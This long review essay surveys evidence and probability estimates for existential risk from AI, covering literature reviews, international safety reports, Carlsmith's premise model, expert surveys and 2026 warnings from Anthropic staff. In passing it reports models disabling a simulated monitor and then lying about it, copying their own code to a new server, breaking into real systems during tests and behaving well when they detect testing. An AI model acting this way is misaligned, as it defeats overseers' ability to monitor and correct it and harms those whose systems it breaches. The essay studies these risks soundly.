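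Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examined one route to catastrophe, in which misaligned AI seeks power. Hadshar read the relevant literature, compiled a database of examples and interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk. Hadshar acknowledges that none of the six was a sceptic.

The strongest evidence was for "specification gaming", in which a system does what its designers specified but not what they wanted. In one case, which caused real harm but nothing close to a takeover, a healthcare program used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, their treatment cost less, and the program rated them as healthier than white patients with fewer chronic illnesses.

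Hadshar found much weaker evidence that AI systems learn goals that match the intended ones in training but diverge from them later. All the examples came from demonstrations, and researchers could not tell whether a system had a wrong goal or was following a poor rule. A program that learned to call tumours malignant when there was a ruler in the photograph would be bad at diagnosis, so developers would be unlikely to deploy it. Hadshar considered the theory behind power-seeking strong but the examples weak. Language models had produced text expressing a desire for power, but they might have been imitating their training data.

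Hadshar judged the case "concerning but inconclusive" overall. Since then, model tests have strengthened the evidence that training can produce unintended motives, while Thorstad and Gallow have weakened the theoretical case. Hadshar's review largely did not cover whether AI will become capable enough to be dangerous, or whether its power-seeking would permanently disempower humanity. Even conclusive evidence of misaligned power-seeking would not settle the second question.

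### The charge that the field is speculative

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reach a harsher verdict in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the assumptions behind predictions of uncontrollable AI. In September 2024 they searched the academic journal databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 records. They removed duplicates and articles not focused on existential risk, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each article. They recorded how its writers defined AI, how they handled time and probability, and whether they considered the material and political conditions that AI depends on.

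Bareis and colleagues found that writers often treat AI as a rival person. Many writers measure it against humans in games and tests, and a considerable proportion link loss of control to mental states such as consciousness. One writer expects AI to develop motives when it becomes aware of its "own mortality". This is a fair criticism of those articles, but it does not apply to Carlsmith's argument, which does not depend on consciousness. His argument also appeared in a report that a search of journal databases would not have covered.

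Probability estimates were also very common. One writer put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5% and assumed it would be an existential risk from the moment it existed. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures give speculation an "aura of perceived objectivity". They also found that almost no one discussed the chips, investment, ownership and regulation that shape AI, though Thorstad did consider physical limits on computing. This omission is the most serious problem they identify, because those conditions affect how many chances people would have to intervene.

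Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries", problems that it would be nice to have in place of the real ones, and that policymakers need not give these futures priority. Their method does not support so strong a conclusion, because the danger could be real even if many articles argue for it from weak premises. They also mostly use words such as "many" instead of counts, so readers cannot tell whether a given fault affects 30 articles or 60. They concede that critical scholars seem to publish outside the databases they searched, so their sample of 81 articles may omit some of the best work on both sides.

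### Official assessments of loss of control

More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in 2023 had asked for a shared account of the evidence. Some of the field's critics took part, including Kapoor, who belonged to the writing group, and Narayanan, who was a senior adviser. The writers used evidence published before December 2025 and made no policy recommendations.

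Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require AI that can undermine control, tends to use that ability harmfully, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot, for instance, has far fewer opportunities to copy itself than a system with access to cloud computing.

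Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, although laboratory tests had produced early signs of the necessary abilities. One model, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what it had done. Another copied what researchers had presented as its own code to a new server. But models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to obtain cloud computing. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to determine whether the behaviour seen in tests would develop into something that could cause a loss of control.

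The reviews' judgements about AI's abilities may soon be out of date. In late 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a finding that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

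In July, the United Nations (2026) released the findings of a 40-member panel, ahead of a fuller assessment in 2027. The members reached "broad consensus" that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. They also wrote that AI agents were already violating instructions in some cases.

However, the two assessments are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the other, and at least two more members of the panel were senior advisers on the earlier assessment. Expert syntheses benefit from many reviewers, but agreed wording can hide how far contributors differ. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which AI undermines human control, and only briefly discuss passive loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI. Their conclusion about loss of control therefore hardly covers gradual disempowerment.

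### Where opposing arguments diverge

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find exactly where opposing arguments diverge. They used 493 episodes, released between 2018 and 2026, of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme that has featured many AI researchers. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and a third combined their results. The models classified each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but had not stated.

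Koçak and colleagues used the models to identify 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the remaining 9,182 pairs. The researchers then used the models to identify "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement. If every type of premise were equally contentious, each type's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises.

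| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Speakers disagreed mostly about what AI will do and how, and much less than expected about present facts or values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually and that people's own AI assistants will block attacks by other AI, much as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without a single error for a century or more. They disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether humanity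 could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues grouped the causal arguments and found that optimists tend to see AI as something people design, while pessimists see it developing abilities and goals that nobody planned. In six optimistic arguments, AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals, and in fourteen pessimistic ones, a misaligned superintelligence has goals that leave no place for humans. Research on what training produces is directly relevant to this disagreement.

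The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and how often they make an argument does not measure its quality. The analysis also depends on how language models interpret conversation. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but this is stronger evidence that premises were extracted accurately than that the analysis correctly identified which disagreement underlies the others, which is harder to judge. Speakers may also have values they never express, although Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion between opposing experts had also shown little moral conflict.

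None of the five categories covers standards of evidence. LeCun says that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. The models classified this as a disagreement about facts, but the two men could agree on the history of technology and still disagree about whether it is good evidence about a disaster that nobody survives.

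### Evidence for an event that has never happened

Hadshar agrees with Bareis and colleagues that the case for catastrophe depends on speculation about future systems, and much of their disagreement is about how to respond to that. Hadshar is concerned because nobody can rule the danger out, while Bareis and colleagues would give it less priority because nobody can confirm it. Further experiments might change how both sides view present AI but still leave them disagreeing about who has the burden of proof.

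The reviewers also disagree about mathematical models. McLean and colleagues want more of them, while Bareis and colleagues regard the field's many calculations as part of the problem. Both have a point, because a model can show which assumptions matter most to a conclusion but can't produce a reliable probability if its inputs are guesses.

Bareis and colleagues go further and claim that these futures cannot be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. That is too sweeping, because Dung's prediction that AI will disempower humanity by 2100 will be disproved if people are still in charge in 2101. A claim that the risk is 10% is harder to refute, because survival is the more likely result even if the claim is correct. Researchers can still test some of the steps towards catastrophe, such as whether training produces AI that resists correction, long before anyone knows the outcome.

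Negative results are hard to interpret, though. If present AI doesn't seek power, Hadshar suggests, that may be because it is not yet capable or goal-directed enough. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will seek power dangerously. Even if the danger is real, there may have been only a 5% chance of seeing such behaviour by now, in which case its absence lowers their estimate to about 49%. If the chance of seeing it by now was 50%, its absence lowers the estimate to 33%.

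Discounting a negative result can therefore be reasonable, but people could use the same reason to dismiss any number of them. Those who expect dangerous power-seeking could avoid this by stating in advance how capable AI must be before they expect to see it. If AI passed that level without showing the behaviour, they would have to lower their estimate substantially.

Laboratory results can overstate or understate the risk. A model that disables monitoring after being told to succeed "at all costs" may never do so in ordinary use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. The most informative experiments would use realistic tasks that do not invite misconduct and that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

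Several of the researchers Hadshar interviewed relied more on conceptual arguments than on experiments, and one put the balance at roughly 60% to 40%. Another said the strongest objection was that conceptual arguments are weaker evidence than what usually justifies very expensive policies, and that accepting them here would mean accepting many other strange-sounding claims. The researcher agreed that such evidence was "easier to spoof".

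The amount of evidence needed depends partly on the action it is meant to justify. Fairly weak evidence might justify requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, since that is a small burden. Halting AI development, as MIRI recommends, would give up large benefits, so it needs a much stronger case. Both Bengio and colleagues and the United Nations panel describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late.

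### How far the reviews consider ontological claims

None of these reviewers set out to assess the literature on ontological risk. McLean and colleagues include AI with poor values among their categories, but not the possibility that AI could change people's values or abilities. Hadshar considers only what AI might do to gain power.

Bareis and colleagues touch on the subject twice. They object that writers who define intelligence in engineering terms end up describing humans as "machine-like entities", which resembles Heidegger's fear about how people would come to see themselves. They also criticise as speculative an article that proposes robot "heirs" to preserve what is best in humanity, but they do not discuss whether such heirs would be a continuation of us.

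Bengio and colleagues come closest, in a chapter on human autonomy. They define autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them, which is very close to what Eisikovits and Krook fear people will lose. In one experiment they cite, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. They also cite the Polish colonoscopy study, but they give the fall in doctors' detection rate as 6%, when it was 6 percentage points. They call the possibility of such effects accumulating across society "highly speculative". The chapter does not consider loss of purpose or of humanity's unique standing.

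Koçak and colleagues also analysed podcast guests' arguments about AI and human relationships, and their analysis may help explain why ontological claims are hard to review in the same way. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, argued that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that, but he considered real human contact preferable. Disagreements about values and definitions were somewhat more common in this debate than the mix of premises would predict, though there were too few arguments to rule out chance. A better study of loneliness would not settle Kuyda and Huberman's disagreement, which is about whether comfort from a machine is the same good as comfort from a person.

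## How likely researchers think catastrophe is, and what the numbers are worth

Many researchers have a "P(doom)", their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports figures of 99% for Roman Yampolskiy and below 1% for Yann LeCun. Grey and Segerie point out that there is no standard method for estimating P(doom), and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Some researchers build an estimate from several smaller judgements, while others ask large numbers of experts for a single figure.

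### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. Soares gave his own estimates in his comments on Carlsmith's report. Multiplying each man's estimates together gives his probability that all six premises are true by 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 85% |
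| Incentives | 80% | 100% |
| Alignment is much harder than building unsafe but attractive systems | 40% | 90% |
| Deployment, with large harmful effects | 65% | 95% |
| Scale, up to permanent disempowerment | 40% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith multiplies his probabilities for six premises: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051. Soares's answer is more than 13 times as high, although their estimates for any single premise differ by at most a factor of 2.4. The premises on alignment and scale contribute most to the gap, and would produce a fivefold difference by themselves. On scale, Carlsmith notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, so a disaster of that size could still fall far short of ending human control.

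Carlsmith calls his figures unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also worries that he may be biased in ways he can't easily correct, because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already concerned about it.

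The number of premises can also affect the result. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the final probability. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while twelve give 28%. As a check, Carlsmith condensed his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he already had the longer version in mind and tried to make the two agree. A short argument can also hide steps that a longer one would make people examine.

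Two other features of the method lower the estimate. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give later ones too little probability. The method also leaves out catastrophes that don't require all six premises to be true, such as one where a system takes power without meeting Carlsmith's definition of a planner. He thought this might justify adding a percentage point or two.

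The structure is still useful for finding out which disagreements matter. *We made a map of the doom debate* describes an online tool that lets users enter their own probabilities for a branching set of scenarios and see how much changing any one of them would affect the total. With Carlsmith's figures, becoming certain that advanced AI is feasible would raise the total only from 5% to 8%. Accepting Soares's figure for scale would raise it to 12%.

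### Multiplying the failures of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne calculate the chance of destruction from four "survival stories", or ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers (a "technical plateau"), a ban on research (a "cultural plateau"), alignment, and oversight of dangerous systems. Destruction requires all four to fail, so they multiply the chance that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance of failure is 50%, the result is about 6%. At 80%, it is about 41%. A strong optimist who puts each at 10% gets 0.01%, while a pessimist who puts each at 90% gets about 66%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nine at each stage and by a factor of 6,561 overall.

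The three philosophers conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a plateau of either kind saves humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, someone would then need to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would succeed if AI did become extremely powerful. The philosophers consider that a lot of confidence, but some sceptics would readily accept it, and 90% confidence would reduce the total risk to 2%. Optimists have to state their assumptions to do this calculation, but it does not show that those assumptions are wrong.

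The case for high failure rates therefore has to come from the difficulties each survival story faces. Technical progress would have to plateau despite enormous investment, and do so early, since large numbers of AIs with roughly human abilities might already be dangerous. A ban would require every major power to give up the benefits of better AI. The philosophers think an accident is one of the most likely causes of such a ban, so preventing accidents could also prevent a ban. In their example, a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a city, so nobody is alarmed and development continues until a later system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. They don't recommend causing or allowing accidents, but they want people to be ready to press for a ban after one.

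Alignment has to overcome the same conflicts over resources and control that make AI dangerous. Oversight always depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch, and the three philosophers ask whether it could last for thousands of years. Even a 0.1% chance of destruction each year would add up to about 5% between 2021 and 2070, and 63% over a thousand years. Low and high estimates may therefore differ partly because they cover different lengths of time.

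That calculation assumes that the annual risk never falls. But AI might also improve safety methods, and the danger might eventually become negligible. The philosophers doubt that this would last, because developers who had made one system safe would use the opportunity to build a more powerful one. That describes today's AI companies reasonably well, but it is a bold prediction that developers will keep behaving this way for the next thousand years.

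### Missing possibilities and shared causes

The two methods tend to err in opposite directions. In a commentary on the survival stories, Dung points out that nobody can be sure they have listed every way to survive, so multiplying the probabilities that the listed ways fail gives an upper bound on the risk. An argument such as Carlsmith's covers only one route to catastrophe, so it gives a lower bound. Dung recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

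Dung's example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AIs, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. Something similar may explain why no single person has ever conquered the world. If this fifth protection had a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed, it would cut the risk in the simplest calculation from 6% to 3%.

In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree to add the fifth story and accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. A reason missing from the list will rarely make the estimate wrong. This comparison overstates the method's reliability, because people have experience of friends missing parties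 but none of a civilisation living alongside superhuman AI. The reply does give good reasons to doubt that the fifth story would protect people much. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining, and the ones that cared about humanity might be weaker because making them safe had limited their abilities.

The bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities that go into them, and they describe different events. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070 and counts any permanent disempowerment that AI forces on people, while the survival stories cover thousands of years and don't count AI rule that leaves people free in their private lives. The two figures can bound the true risk only if they refer to the same outcome and period.

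A more serious difficulty is that these protections, like the barriers to extinction, can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world enters an all-out race to build AI. In a race, each of the four protections has a 90% chance of failing. Without one, each has a 10% chance. Any one protection then fails half the time, just as in the simplest calculation. But the chance that all four fail is

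0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33

The risk is 33% instead of 6%, although no protection has become less reliable on average. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow for this in theory, because they ask how likely each protection is to fail if the earlier ones have failed. In this example, the correct figure for the second protection is 82%, since the failure of the first is strong evidence of a race. Someone who kept using 50% would badly underestimate the risk. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the same problem within alignment, where developers may hope that combining several methods will keep them safe, even though the methods could all fail together.

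Carlsmith's estimate could be too low if the events it covers share causes. The competition that leads companies to deploy an unsafe system may also keep governments from containing it. If so, anyone who estimates the chances of deployment and of large-scale harm separately will underestimate the second.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In the largest survey of the subject, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, for example, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%. The figure reported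 for "the average researcher" can therefore triple depending on whether the writer uses the median or the mean.

Grace and colleagues also worded the question in several ways. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane report that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The magazine article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presented critics' objections, including the argument that such fears distract from present harms. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that people have underestimated how robust the survey is, partly because her team had described its methods too briefly. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, so the well-known 5% reflects what researchers thought in 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI.

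Who is asked can matter even more than how the question is worded. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the same question. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, which likely explains much of the difference. But the organisers had also added a remark about AI development continuing unimpeded, offered ranges instead of asking for an exact number, and asked more than two years later. Nobody can tell from the two results how much each change contributed.

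Field's survey is more useful for understanding why experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with statements about AI rather than giving probabilities. Their answers fell roughly into two outlooks. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, while others expected it to become an agent that might be impossible to control. Those who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch a bad system off.

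| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% |

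At least a fifth of these experts must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. The two views are compatible, since someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% may find public warnings exaggerated and still want researchers to work on the problem.

Only 21% of the experts knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew more about AI safety were less likely to dismiss the danger. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

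The causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also ran a small experiment that counts slightly against the explanation. Most participants read a short warning about advanced technology, and the others read an ordinary news article. None of the warnings changed opinions by a clearly measurable amount, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample. Because the survey's response rate was about 10%, it is a better guide to which beliefs go together than to how many experts hold them.

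### Forecasters with a track record

Expertise in AI may not make researchers good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts on those threats. Others were "superforecasters", people who have predicted events unusually accurately, though the institute notes that their record covers only short periods. Participants had to explain their reasoning and try to persuade one another.

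The experts and superforecasters did not converge on AI, and the experts generally thought extinction much more likely. Excluding seven answers of zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters' and experts' answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. So there is no strong reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates because of their record, or the experts' high estimates because of their knowledge. Even if one group had clearly done better on events three years away, it might have no advantage in predicting an unprecedented event that could be decades away.

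The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round that asked about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die. This definition is easier to check than "doom", but it includes disasters from which humanity could recover and leaves out permanent disempowerment.

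Survey figures are easily mistaken for probabilities, as happened with an earlier LEAP result. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that a scenario of rapid progress best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the report first presented as the probability of rapid progress. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a critic objected that the question was about how the panel would vote, and the institute corrected its wording. The two are very different, because an expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would reject the rapid scenario.

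### The warnings of September 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that executives often soften their language in public but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

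Hubinger's figure is a much stronger claim than Carlsmith's revised estimate of 2022, although both are above 10%. Carlsmith's estimate covered 48 years, and a 10% risk over that period is roughly 0.2% a year if the risk is steady. Hubinger's covered ten years, which makes the same 10% about 1% a year. Hubinger was also speaking only of extinction, while Carlsmith included futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

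VandeHei and Allen called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Marks's remark about senior staff is similarly ambiguous, because senior employees probably know more about the newest systems but have also usually spent longer among colleagues who share their fears. The warnings would be better evidence if the companies let outsiders examine whatever had alarmed their staff.

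Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not said what to do. A warning can be correct even if the person who gives it has no remedy. However, a probability of catastrophe isn't enough to choose a policy, because people also need to know how much each policy would reduce it. For example, a 1% risk that a cheap measure could halve would be a much better reason to pass a law than a 10% risk that nobody could change. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest in a footnote that the more relevant figure may be the chance of doom given a particular safety strategy.

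Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). This kind of warning is more useful because it specifies an ability and a timeframe, so others can test models for that ability long before any catastrophe.

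Security experts questioned whether the incidents behind the warnings, such as the break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI models that Coxon had mentioned, were signs of something worse. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who said the incidents so far had generally been security failures and that better security might be the easier place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring. Existing defences are designed for human attackers, who have to sleep, and Aggarwal thought thousands of coordinated agents would eventually find a way through.

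Anthropic changed its explanation of similar incidents over the summer. In July the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that engineers had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it mainly blamed its operations. After finding a fourth case in September, it put more emphasis on the models' reckless and biased reasoning. The explanation matters for an estimate like Carlsmith's, because incidents caused by the models' reasoning are a reason to raise the figure for the third premise. If the main cause was poor security, companies can correct it, and the incidents are weak evidence about alignment.

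### Whether the numbers are fit for use

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but there is no comparable record of civilisations that built advanced AI. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor gave this as one of their main reasons for thinking that estimates of existential risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. They said that without past cases or an established theory to calculate from, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement, and the number makes that judgement look more exact than it is. They added that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, which someone else's intuition doesn't provide.

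It is also very hard to learn whose intuition is good. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk over the next ten years at 10% and another at 1%, and we trust them equally. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, our confidence in the second forecaster should rise only from 50% to about 52%. If the catastrophe does happen, any survivors will be in no position to use the result.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score than forecasts of catastrophe. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of progress forecasts with what had happened, and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached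 94% by September.

Todd's results are a reason to distrust low estimates of catastrophe that depend on AI developing slowly. They don't directly support high estimates, because the risk depends on more than the speed of progress. Faster progress might give people less time to solve alignment, but it might also produce better tools for solving it.

Carlsmith makes a good case against abandoning numbers altogether. Governments and companies have to make decisions that amount to bets about the risk, even if nobody writes down the odds. "Significant risk" may mean 1% to one reader and 40% to another, and giving numbers at least lets them see that they disagree. These are reasons to use numbers to make reasoning clear, but not to treat 5% as a measurement, which Carlsmith himself warns against, or to choose a policy that would be right at 5% and wrong at 2%. Policies based on such estimates are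 safest when they make sense across most of the plausible range.

### What better estimates would need

Engineers faced a milder form of this problem with nuclear power. In 1975, when few serious accidents had occurred, American regulators published a study of reactor safety. The study used fault trees, which start from a disaster and work back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, and event trees, which start from a fault and follow what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Engineers could estimate the chance that a pump or valve would fail, then combine such estimates to calculate the chance of a meltdown.

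Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why risk modelling is harder for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor's parts might fail, but a general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can produce errors that look like correct answers, and nobody fully understands how it reaches its decisions. Methods from computer security assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. European regulators already expect companies with the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but they have not defined it, and Jackson and colleagues find no agreement about what it is.

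One method they discuss, the Bayesian network, represents shared causes directly. It is a diagram of which events affect which others, with a probability for each link. The earlier AI race example is a very small network in which four protections depend on a single cause, the race. New evidence can also change a network's estimates. If people tried to agree on a ban and failed, a race would look more likely, and the estimated risk in that example would rise from 33% to 66%. In the version with independent protections, the same news would raise it only from 6% to 12.5%.

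Larger networks need far more probabilities, which experts find hard to estimate accurately. If those probabilities were guesses, the result would still be a guess, but others could find and replace the weakest parts. Another method avoids false precision by placing each risk in a broad band and recording the assumptions behind it.

Jackson and colleagues think that mathematics must be supplemented by independent evaluation, rules about who may see sensitive details, and institutions that keep risk models up to date. METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates why, since the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Jackson and colleagues' own work covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. These are better suited to calculation than "doom" because each breaks down into steps that researchers can test, such as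 whether a model helps a novice complete a particular stage of an attack.

### Why these figures do not cover ontological risk

None of these calculations or surveys measures the chance that AI will change what human beings are. A researcher who expects people to survive and stay in charge could answer Grace and colleagues' question with 0% and still expect people to lose much of their judgement or sense of purpose. Public opinion surveys don't measure this chance either. If 64% of Americans expect AI to undermine purpose, the chance of that happening isn't necessarily 64%.

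Someone who wanted such an estimate could use Carlsmith's method and give a probability to each step between a lost skill and a change in what people are. Long studies of skill loss would improve some of those figures, but not the last, which depends on a judgement about value. Carlsmith's argument also ends with a value judgement, but most people would agree that being permanently forced out of power would be a disaster, so he could give that premise 95% while admitting that he had not thought about it very much. People do not agree in the same way about a contented population that lets machines decide. Two people could accept the same forecast in every detail, yet one could give the last step 5% and the other 95%.
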